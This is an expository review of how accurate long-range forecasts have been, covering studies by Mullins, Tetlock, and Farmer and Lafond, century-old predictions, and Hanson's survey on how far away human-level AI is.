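*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest score, an average of 0.76 on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Kott and Perconti drew 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided", from 1990s forecasts about ground warfare around 2020. The forecasts came from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a US Army project, a book by a defence analyst and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields.

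Fye and colleagues (2013), whose results Kott and Perconti report, found much lower accuracy with a stricter rule. They counted a technology forecast as a success only if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts.

Suppose a writer said in 1996 that armies would have a certain weapon in 2020, and a company put it on sale in 2001. Kott and Perconti would give this forecast full marks, because they asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would fail it, because they allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, here about seven years, and the weapon came nineteen years early. Both rules are reasonable. An army deciding what to research mainly needs to know which technologies are coming, while a person told that something is 150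 years away needs to know how accurate that date is.

Kott and Perconti also used a lenient test of whether a system existed. A system counted if it had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in any developed country. They didn't require adoption because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it, and a test based on adoption would measure politics as well as technology. Other choices moved the score in both directions. They left out statements that were too vague to grade, and they rewrote hedged forecasts as definite ones, which probably lowered the forecasters' score. The paper came out in 2018, about two years before the forecast period ended.

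Some pairs of statements on the list contradict each other, so one statement in each pair will be scored as correct almost whatever happens. One is that a combat aircraft will carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft, and another is that no ground or air platform will have laser weapons. A similar pair deals with electromagnetic guns.

As in Albright's study, accuracy varied greatly by subject. Statements about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti suspect that differences in the nature and maturity of the technologies explain the gap, but they do not claim to know.

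They did not count technologies that appeared without anyone having forecast them, an omission they regard as especially serious. A person who says "not for a century" risks this kind of error, and a list of things people expected cannot show how common it is.

### Accuracy at longer horizons

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) is the largest of these studies. Carie Mullins works for Bryce Space and Technology, the consultancy whose analysis of older technology forecasts led to the paper by Fye and colleagues. She co-authored that paper and kept its 30% rule. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Muehlhauser worked, commissioned the study. Muehlhauser picked 17 reports published between 1964 and 2000, including the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*, United Nations population projections and NASA's plans for space. He looked for careful work written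 for a serious audience, so the sample probably makes forecasters look more accurate than they generally are.

Mullins and her colleagues excluded one report because it only cited other people's forecasts. From the other 16, they took 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Eight were too vague to assess, and the team could check 435 of the remaining 761, usually against two or more independent sources. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 counted as a success if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If a report gave a range of years, the event had to happen within it. Of the 435 forecasts checked, 152 (35%) succeeded.

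| Horizon | Forecasts checked | Success rate | Chance for a random date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | about 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 128 | 33% | about 17% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% | about 31% |

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts succeeded less often at longer horizons, but Mullins found no such decline. Muehlhauser's preference for careful reports may explain some of the difference. The forecasts' subject matter does not explain it, because the technology forecasts Mullins studied succeeded 37% of the time, slightly more often than the other forecasts she studied.

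But the 30% rule allows larger errors on longer forecasts, from three years on a ten-year forecast to nine years on a thirty-year one. If the success rate stays level as the horizon lengthens, the errors in years are growing too.

The last column of the table is based on Mullins's formula for an uninformed guess. She assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the sum of the longest horizon in her sample (36 years) and the largest error she kept (23 years). A forecast *t* years ahead counts as correct within a window of 1 + 0.6*t* years, so a random date succeeds with probability (1 + 0.6*t*)/59. Mullins averages this over horizons from 1 to 36 years and gets 21%. But all her forecasts were for at least ten years ahead, and a random date is more likely to succeed at longer horizons, so the table averages only over the horizons in each row. By that standard, the forecasters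 did almost three times as well as guessing at ten years, but hardly better than guessing beyond twenty.

Under the same rule, a forecast of "150 years" would succeed if the capability arrived between 105 and 195 years later. That range covers almost all of the period from 100 to 200 years, so anyone confident that a technology is 100 to 200 years away is in effect confident that a 150-year forecast would pass Mullins's test. About a third of the forecasts she scored passed it, at horizons of no more than 36 years.

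Mullins also concludes that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. She set aside twelve forecasts with errors of more than 23 years, all of them failures, which left 423. Of these, she could use only the 236 whose events had happened. An invention predicted for 1990 that still does not exist, for example, was forecast too early by an unknown number of years, so it is left out. Including such forecasts would probably tip the balance towards dates that were too early.

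That tilt would not show that distant dates are reliable, because the sample contains hardly any forecasts that a technology is far away. In her guide to ambiguous wording, Mullins treats "X years away" as a negative forecast, meaning that something will not happen before a certain time. She reports in her appendix that the data contain no negative forecasts. Muehlhauser found at least one, which correctly said that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. So the study mostly tests people who expected something to happen.

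### Trends and expert panels

Mullins sorted the forecasts by how their makers had arrived at them. The table leaves out two small groups, with seven and eight forecasts.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 80 | 48% |
| Judging a trend without measurements | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or economic models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
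| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The gap in accuracy between forecasts based on measured trends and those based on expert opinion is unlikely to be due to chance, and it fits Albright's explanation of why computing forecasts did well. It also gives reason to doubt most claims about distant AI, because a date like Brooks's 2200 is an expert's opinion, not an extension of a measured trend.

Mullins reports that every method beats a random guess, but her test cannot show this for the experts. It assumes that a method does at least as well as guessing and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. In the main analysis, the experts' success rate was lower than that of a random guess, but not low enough to contradict the assumption. In the appendix, Mullins runs the test on all 61 forecasts, and there the experts do worse than guessing at the usual 5% threshold.

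Nearly all of the expert forecasts come from the *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote in 1964 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used the Delphi method, which RAND researchers had developed in the 1950s to pool expert opinion without a meeting. The organisers send each expert a questionnaire asking, for example, by what year an event has a 50% chance of having happened. They then show everyone the median answer and the range containing the middle half of the answers, without names, and ask experts outside that range for their reasons. The experts read these reasons and answer again. Gordon and Helmer ran four rounds with panels on scientific breakthroughs, population growth, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, and asked for forecasts up to fifty years ahead.

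Anonymity stops a famous or talkative expert from swaying the others. But experts can still move towards the median simply because it is the median, so they may agree more by the final round without having learned anything.

The 16% success rate is still weak evidence against expert panels in general. About a quarter of the expert forecasts looked 36 years ahead, to 2000, and all of those failed. Without them the success rate would be about 22%. Many of the forecasts were also vague. Gordon and Helmer's panels expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases in 2000, although vaccines against particular diseases had been in use for decades. They also predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, a description that already fit the bazooka of 1942. The experts presumably meant something more advanced, but the researchers who checked the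 forecasts had to judge them as written.

Reports that used the same method also differed greatly in accuracy. Among those that extended measured trends, 68% of the forecasts in NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded, compared with 20% in a United Nations report on agriculture. Mullins had so few reports for each method that the differences between methods may reflect the quality of the reports or the difficulty of their subjects as much as the methods themselves.

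Only 19 of the events the experts predicted had happened and stayed in Mullins's analysis, while another 39 had not happened. The 19 came about six years earlier on average than the experts had predicted, though vague statements like the one about rocket weapons may explain part of that gap.

Another Delphi study did much better, but its panel had an easier task than Gordon and Helmer's experts, who had to name dates. In 1981 the panel predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years and that the other nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the panel probably knew something.

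### Why Muehlhauser learned little from the scores

Muehlhauser had hoped to learn how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he gives seven reasons why he learned little from past forecasting exercises.

His first two reasons are that some forecasts are vague and that even precise ones can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast was precise: the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. A 1964 forecast was vaguer, predicting a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, the early internet qualifies, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that Mullins's team found disagreed, and one of them counted people aged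 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are, which makes these studies much less useful for judging confident claims. If half of someone's predictions come true, they were well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Kahn and Wiener are the exception, since they did state their confidence, and it was far too high.

A success rate also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Anyone can score well by predicting that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years. Comparing the forecasts with a simple method, such as a poll of educated people from the same year, would help, but the old exercises seldom include this comparison. Mullins used a random guess as the comparison, but Muehlhauser is not convinced by it.

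Muehlhauser's remaining reasons concern the forecasters and the design of the studies. As far as he can tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever checked the forecasts afterward, so the forecasters had little reason to work hard at accuracy. The studies were not controlled experiments, so they can't show whether a group succeeded because of its method, its subject or its members. Old reports may also be a poor guide to forecasts that people make today with better training. Muehlhauser thinks more highly of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasters, but most of their results concern much shorter periods.

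Muehlhauser also objects that Mullins scored every forecast as a prediction of when something would *first* happen. In 1975 NASA predicted that in 1985 its deep-space stations in California, Spain and Australia would consist of two 64-metre antennas and one 26-metre antenna. Mullins's team found that the stations already had this arrangement in 1972, so they marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years, although NASA was describing the stations as they would be in 1985, not predicting when the arrangement would begin. Other forecasts that gave no date for a change received an error of zero. Such mistakes could move the overall success rate either way, and they also affect her finding that early and late errors balance. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, but thinks others could regrade its forecasts by different rules.

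### Why graders disagree about the same futurists

People have also graded individual futurists and reached very different verdicts. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke, whose two kinds of failed prediction are described in the previous section. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right. These three were famous for their fiction, so Arb took predictions only from their non-fiction. It searched 475 files, about a third of that work, and graded hundreds of predictions in about eight weeks. The table covers those that looked at least thirty years ahead.

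| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate with ambiguous cases as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the higher rates and calls the overall record "fine". He is most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He thinks Clarke's record is solid but less striking, and Heinlein's is bad. Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it went beyond what people commonly expected at the time. Among the harder predictions, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein 1 right and 16 wrong.

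Most of the predictions had no date, and Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The scores, like Kott and Perconti's average, therefore measure how well these writers predicted which technologies would arrive more than how well they predicted when.

The software engineer Dan Luu graded a different group of futurists, taken from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and reached a much harsher conclusion. According to the forum post *dan luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he argues, partly in reply to Karnofsky and Arb, that the record of futurists is "overall quite bad". He gave the physicist Michio Kaku a success rate of 3%, Kurzweil 7% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. He could not rate several others because their predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future.

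Luu found some good records, mostly among people who wrote about one field they knew deeply. The programmer Steve Yegge, who wrote about the technology industry, got half of his predictions right. But Luu chose these people from memory, which he says could bias the comparison. His explanation that deep knowledge of a field helps is also hard to reconcile with Wise's finding that specific expertise made no difference, although Wise studied a different period and many more people.

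Graders have differed widely over Kurzweil's predictions. He has claimed that 86% of them were right. Luu's 7% comes from a list of predictions on Wikipedia that one of Kurzweil's admirers had used to support the 86%. Karnofsky cites two outside gradings of the predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. For 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. These gradings covered different predictions from Luu's, so the results can't be compared directly with his.

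Much of the disagreement over scores comes from how the forecasts were worded. In 1964 Clarke said that in perhaps fifty years a person could conduct business from Tahiti or Bali "just as well" as from London. Karnofsky counts this as correct, assuming Clarke meant business calls. A stricter grader could object that people still pay a great deal for offices in London. Heinlein predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that medicine would conquer it, so a grader who saw only one of these predictions would get a misleading picture of him.

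Graders also have to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and grade the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already graded. Arb had found 14 predictions and the model found 15, partly because it split or combined Asimov's statements differently. Ten predictions were on both lists, and the model gave seven of those the same grade as Arb. Spicer had already adjusted his instructions to bring the model closer to Arb, because its grades were generally harsher at first.

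The scores also don't account for how difficult each prediction was, so a forecaster can score well by being cautious. Luu's top scorer, the economist Bryan Caplan, got 100%, largely by betting against other people's extreme predictions. That is a useful skill, but predicting in 1964 that people would read on their phones takes a different one.

Karnofsky and Luu also have different purposes. Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wants to know whether long-range predictions deserve any attention. Being right about half the time on hard questions is enough for that. Luu wants to know which methods produce predictions he can believe, and he finds that most futurists' methods do not.

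Karnofsky judges past forecasters less harshly than Luu does, but his verdict is not much more encouraging for confident claims. He agrees that forecasters were overconfident, but rejects the charge that they could not make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He writes that people often get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right and sometimes present those predictions with great confidence.

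## What is known about accuracy at a horizon of a century?

Nobody appears to have scored a large collection of hundred-year forecasts as Mullins did for shorter ones. Most studies that score forecasts stop at horizons of about 30 years, and her longest was 36. Her finding that forecasts were no less accurate at longer horizons therefore covers only about a third of the low end of "100 to 200 years".

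Some indirect evidence exists. A few popular collections of hundred-year forecasts have reached their target dates, and they show what kinds of things people predicted correctly. Researchers have also measured how forecast errors grow over shorter periods, and these measurements can be cautiously extrapolated to longer ones.

### Forecasts from 1893 and 1900

Before the World's Columbian Exposition opened in Chicago in 1893, the American Press Association asked 74 well-known Americans to describe life a hundred years later. They included the politician William Jennings Bryan and the industrialist George Westinghouse (*Fair of the Future*, 2024). The historian Dave Walter republished their replies in 1992. According to a review of his book in the magazine *American Heritage* (1993), most contributors chose one or two topics from a list and seem to have written their answers quickly.

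John Elfreth Watkins, a former civil engineer, listed 29 predictions in *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years* (1900), an article for the Ladies' Home Journal. In his introduction, which Playing in the World Game's *Predictions from 1900* reproduces, he said he had asked leading scientists and scholars to forecast their own fields up to 2001. If so, the article is an early expert survey with a horizon of a century. But Mental Floss' *Fact Check* points out that he does not name any of the experts.

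| Forecaster | Forecast for a century later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| John Wanamaker, Postmaster General, 1893 | Telephones within everyone's reach | True; most American homes had one by 1960 |
| Charles Foster, Treasury Secretary, 1893 | Cheap electric power everywhere | True; nearly all American homes had it by 1960 |
| John Ingalls, former senator, 1893 | New York to London by air in a day | True from the 1950s |
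| Thomas De Witt Talmage, preacher, 1893 | Many people living to 150 | False |
| Asa Matthews, Treasury official, 1893 | A United States of about 60 states across both Americas | False |
| Watkins, 1900 | Photographs telegraphed from any distance | True by the 1930s |
| Watkins, 1900 | Doctors able to see a living heart at work | True; X-rays, discovered in 1895, already showed its outline |
| Watkins, 1900 | No wild animals outside menageries | False |
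| Watkins, 1900 | Airships unable to compete for passengers or freight | False by the late 1950s |

*A Look Ahead* (Futility Closet, 2012) quotes Talmage and Matthews, and *The next (last) 100 Years* (Rose, 2007) quotes Watkins on photographs and airships.

Readers of the 1893 forecasts have reached opposite conclusions about their accuracy. Paul Craig, reviewing Walter's book for the American Physical Society (APS, 1995), wrote "How wrong they were!" The American Heritage reviewer thought one could draw up an impressive list of good guesses, mostly on technical and economic subjects. Both reviewers give examples, and some essays contain evidence for either view. Ingalls correctly predicted that people would cross the Atlantic in a day, but he also expected them to call for a private dirigible as readily as for a buggy, and the railway to become as obsolete as the stagecoach.

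Quoting a contributor selectively can reverse their meaning. American Heritage cites the title of an essay by the editor James W. Sullivan, "The Future Is a Fancyland Palace", as an example of the general optimism. Mental Floss quotes more of the essay, in which Sullivan says he cannot enter this palace and is "unable to prophesy".

Watkins has a better reputation. Language Log's *A language of condensed words expressing condensed ideas* judges him more successful on balance than most science fiction. The Mental Floss check, which goes through 26 of his predictions one at a time, is the closest thing to a systematic grading. Nobody seems to have graded either collection by fixed rules, so neither has a success rate to compare with those in the previous section.

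The successful forecasts are also little evidence that people can predict dates. Wanamaker and Foster were describing the 1990s, but most of what they predicted had arrived by 1960. Newspapers were printing photographs sent by wire some 65 years before Watkins's deadline. Under Mullins's 30% rule, a forecast for 100 years ahead is correct only if the event happens between year 70 and year 130, so most of these successes would fail.

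Two of the forecasts come closer to claiming that a capability is a century away. Watkins's experts accepted that airships would fly, but denied that they would compete for traffic in the twentieth century. By the late 1950s, more people were crossing the Atlantic by air than by sea. Westinghouse, whose company made railway brakes, thought electric trains running at 100 miles an hour would be unprofitable because of the cost of power. Japan opened a faster line in 1964, and it soon made money.

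Westinghouse did much better on the example he chose. He expected trains to travel at a steady 40 miles an hour and to reach Chicago from New York in a little over 20 hours. Foster expected the trip to take seven or eight. Amtrak's direct train still takes about 20 hours, but most people now fly. Westinghouse understood trains and had calculated the distance a fast one needs to stop, but he was forecasting how people would travel, and the airplane, an invention outside his field, changed that.

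Several other inventions are almost entirely missing from the 1893 forecasts. American Heritage found nobody who foresaw computers or the petrol-driven car, although Karl Benz had been selling cars in Germany for several years. Only Octavus Cohen, a drama critic, imagined something like television, and hardly anyone mentioned flight. Kott and Perconti did not count omissions like these in their scores.

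### Which forecasts people remember

Watkins's article probably makes the century forecasts of 1900 look better than they were, because writers rediscovered it for getting a good deal right. This distortion is a *selection effect*, which arises when people are more likely to record or remember some cases than others. The Saturday Evening Post (2011), whose sister magazine published the article, remarks that most forecasts are soon forgotten and that Watkins deserves to be remembered.

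Claims that something will not happen for a century are subject to the opposite selection effect, because the failures get more attention. People celebrate the invention and mock the expert who ruled it out, whereas journalists have nothing to report when a claim holds. Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away and Piet Hut's that computer mastery of Go was a hundred years away are well known because the aeroplane and AlphaGo came early.

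Suppose experts confidently claim that each of 100 inventions is at least a century away. Ten of the inventions appear within 50 years, and writers quote only the claims about those ten. Someone who sees only the quotations may conclude that such claims always fail, although the other 90 have held so far. Even if writers quote surviving claims a tenth as often as failed ones, readers will see ten failures and nine survivals.

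The full record could still show that the experts were overconfident. The 90 surviving claims have fifty years left, and if inventions keep appearing at the same rate, nine more will fail. If each expert was 95% sure, about five claims should fail over the whole century, and only two or three in the first half. Ten have already failed, about four times as many as expected. The experts in this example are usually right but badly overconfident, and nobody could learn either fact from the ten quotations alone, because they could have come from ten claims or from a thousand.

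In his Open Philanthropy essay, Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of anecdotes, with defenders listing forecasts that look prescient and critics listing forecasts that failed badly.

### Waits that lasted a century

Some inventions did take about a century. George Cayley wrote in 1809 that he expected practical flying machines soon, and the Wrights flew 94 years later. Charles Babbage described a general-purpose mechanical computer in 1837, and engineers first completed general-purpose computers in the 1940s. A forecast of a hundred years would have been about right in both cases, but no one is well known for making one. The examples are also a biased sample, because people remember Cayley and Babbage as pioneers of machines that were eventually built.

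Mathematics has a more complete record. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved, and we often know both the year it was posed and the year it was settled. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* presents data that AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The researchers used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical statisticians use to study survival. For each age, it takes the conjectures still open and finds what share of them mathematicians settled next. Unsolved conjectures therefore stay in the data for as long as they have been open.

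The share of conjectures still open fell roughly exponentially, so a conjecture's chance of being settled in a given year was about the same however long it had been open. The fitted half-life was 117 years (rounded to "about 100" in Bergal's summary). On the fitted curve, mathematicians settle about 45% of conjectures in the first century and another 25% in the second, leaving 30% open after 200 years.

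For a conjecture on this list, a forecast of "not within a century" would therefore be right slightly more than half the time. A forecast of "between 100 and 200 years" would be right only a quarter of the time, even though the typical wait is about a century. As the first section explains, 25% is the maximum for such a forecast if the hazard is constant.

Bergal lists several biases in the data. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. They may also pay more attention to conjectures that turned out to be especially hard, which would make the estimate too long. The far end of the curve depends on few cases, and the researchers left out the last point, at 750 years, because their software could not fit a value of zero. Bergal suggests the result may help estimate how long open theoretical problems in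 AI will take to solve, to the extent that they resemble problems in mathematics.

The rate at which open mathematical problems are solved may already be changing. Scientific American reports that language models have helped settle some of the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, mostly by finding and combining existing results. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human help. The mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted around the year 2000 that computers would completely change pure mathematics "during the next century". According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, this is starting to happen. Gowers has twice seen a model solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. An exponential curve fitted to the past assumes that the chance of a solution is the same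 every year, so it could not have predicted such a change.

### Scores for forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from experts in the 1980s and 1990s and published the scores in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked for probabilities and scored every forecast that had come due, so selective quotation does not skew his results. The short-term forecasts were for one or two years ahead, and the long-term ones were usually for three to five. Open Philanthropy reproduces the main figures.

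| Forecasters | Horizon | Calibration score (lower is better) | Discrimination score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Short-term | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Experts | Long-term | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts | Short-term | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Non-experts | Long-term | 0.020 | 0.021 |

The calibration scores mean that stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points at both horizons. On discrimination, which measures how well forecasters separated events that happened from those that did not, experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes in the short term and about 13% in the longer term. Tetlock later wrote that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and people often repeat this as if nothing can be known beyond five years. Muehlhauser expected a much larger drop in accuracy when he first heard the claim.

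Some of Tetlock's questions had a 25-year horizon, and the last of these came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored two groups of these questions in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including successful secessions.

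The table shows their Brier scores. A Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The last two columns show what a forecaster would have scored by always predicting no change, or by always giving the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

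| Subject | Years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | Always "no change" | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear powers | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear powers | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

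Errors grew with the horizon, but experts on nuclear weapons still did well at 25 years. On average they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders. Forecasters' scores on that topic were about a third better at five and ten years than the score from always forecasting the true frequency, but only about an eighth better at 25.

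Tetlock and colleagues suggest that knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb is more solid than knowledge of why borders move. They also acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects in a calm period, which they describe as loading the dice in the forecasters' favor. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all their answers were zero.

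Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and extended it beyond 25 years. On this projection, the nuclear experts still beat a constant forecast of 50% after a century, while forecasts about borders become no better than 50% soon after year 50. The curve is based on scores at three horizons, and 50% is an easy standard to beat. Predicting no change in any country's nuclear status requires no knowledge of the subject, yet it scored 0.12 at 25 years.

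The 1997 group also estimated the probability that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within the next 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The hundred-year forecasts run to 2097. Nuclear experts gave an average of 5% for ten years and 40% for a hundred, while non-experts gave 13% and 42%. A constant 5% risk per decade compounds to 40% over a century, which matches the experts' average, but a 13% risk per decade compounds to 75%, far more than the non-experts' 42%.

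These are group averages, and some of the non-experts may have expected the danger to fade. But people generally underestimate how fast a small risk accumulates. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which becomes 63% over a hundred years if each year is independent. The same mistake could affect claims about technology, because someone who is sure that an invention will not come in the next few years can easily be just as sure about the whole century.

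### Extending a trend for a hundred years

Watkins's population forecast shows how a small error in a growth rate becomes a large error in population over a century. He predicted between 350 and 500 million people in the United States and its possessions. Scientific American's *Remembrance of Things Future* compares this with about 304 million some years after his deadline, and calls the forecast not a bad estimate given a 1900 population of only 76 million. The census of 2000 counted 281 million. The population had to grow by 1.5% to 1.9% a year to reach Watkins's range, but it grew by 1.3%. That difference of a few tenths of a percentage point put the middle of his range about 50% too high. He may also have allowed for new territory, since he expected Nicaragua to ask to join the Union.

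Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow for the cost of a technology. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost falls by the same amount each year on average, plus or minus a random shock, and that the shocks are permanent. The forecaster measures the average yearly change over the past *m* years and extends it for *t* years. The variance of the error, which is the average of its square, is then proportional to

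t + t²/m.

The *t* term comes from the shocks, which accumulate over time. The *t*²/*m* term comes from the forecaster's error in measuring the trend. If the measured rate is slightly wrong, the forecast drifts further from the true trend every year. A longer record makes the measured rate more accurate. With 30 years of data, the two terms are equal at a horizon of 30 years. At 100 years, the term for trend error makes up more than three quarters of the total.

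With 30 years of data, the formula gives 13.3 at ten years and 433 at a hundred. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 5.7 times as large at a hundred years as at ten. The table applies this to a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year, with random shocks of about 10% a year. Shocks of that size are roughly typical for that rate of progress in Farmer and Lafond's data.

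| Years ahead | t + t²/m | Typical error compared with 10 years | Cost typically wrong by a factor of | Arrival date typically wrong by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.3 | 1 | 1.4 | 4 years |
| 20 | 33.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 6 years |
| 50 | 133 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 12 years |
| 100 | 433 | 5.7 | 8 | 21 years |
| 150 | 900 | 8.2 | 20 | 30 years |

The last column assumes that a capability arrives when the cost of something falls to a known level, so an error in the cost becomes an error in the date. If the cost falls by 10% a year, a cost that is 10% too high means a delay of about one year. The error in years grows more slowly than the horizon, so it shrinks as a share of the wait, from over a third at ten years to about a fifth at a hundred.

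If the extrapolated trend reaches the required cost in year 150, the formula gives about a 1% chance that the capability arrives before year 100 and about a 10% chance that it arrives after year 200, which leaves nearly 90% for the years between. So a confident claim of "100 to 200 years" could be reasonable for someone who has measured a steady trend for 30 years and knows exactly what cost the technology must reach.

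The date becomes much less certain if the forecaster does not know the required cost. If costs fall by 10% a year, a thousandfold uncertainty in that figure makes the date uncertain by 69 years. A slow or erratic trend also makes the date less certain. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of aluminium fell by about 2% a year, with shocks of about 8%. For a technology with a similar trend, the typical error on a date 150 years away would be around 120 years.

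Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making more than 6,000 forecasts from various points in the past and comparing them with what happened. Most of the forecasts used only five years of data. A slightly extended version of the formula, in which a shock in one year partly carries over into the next, fitted the errors well. None of the forecasts reached more than 20 years ahead, so any figure for a hundred years applies the formula at five times the longest horizon they tested.

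They also tested only technologies that were improving. They dropped 13 of the 66 in their collection because costs showed no clear fall, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone making an early forecast could not have known whether a technology's costs would clearly fall. For decades, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

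The formula stops applying if the rate of progress changes. Farmer and Lafond found several such breaks in their data, but not enough to spoil forecasts over 20 years. A century leaves time for many more, and if the rate drifts, the variance can grow even faster than the square of the horizon. They note that computers have improved at an accelerating rate over long periods, and that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation for 50 years or less. A forecaster who extended an early, slower trend in computing would have predicted that later machines would arrive decades after they actually did.

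Coal is one of the few cases with a price record longer than a century. Its price after inflation has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years and was much the same in the 2010s as in 1890, so a forecast of no change made in 1890 would have done well. But coal was already being mined and sold then, and there is no price record for a machine that can do everything people can do. Forecasters who want to predict such a machine by extending a trend have to use another trend, such as the cost of computing, and then guess how much computing the machine would need.

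## What reasons have been given for placing human-level AI a century or more away?

Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, which gave him a trend he could extend without guessing how much computing a human-level machine would need. Brooks, drawing on half a century of work on AI and robots, argues that people read too much into demonstrations and that new technology takes decades to spread. Other sceptics point to abilities that no machine has and that nobody yet knows how to build.

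### Hanson's survey of specialists

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that in twenty years the parts of AI that use probability had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability, without noticeable acceleration. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and he based the guess on comparing what he saw at an August 2012 conference on uncertainty in AI with what he remembered of the field from 21 years earlier. A few others at the conference roughly agreed. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson concluded that there was probably "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

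Over the next five years he put the same question to specialists he met at talks and workshops.

| Year | Specialist | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | Steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Representing knowledge | 10% | Steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | – |
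| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early stages of human vision | 5% | Slower |
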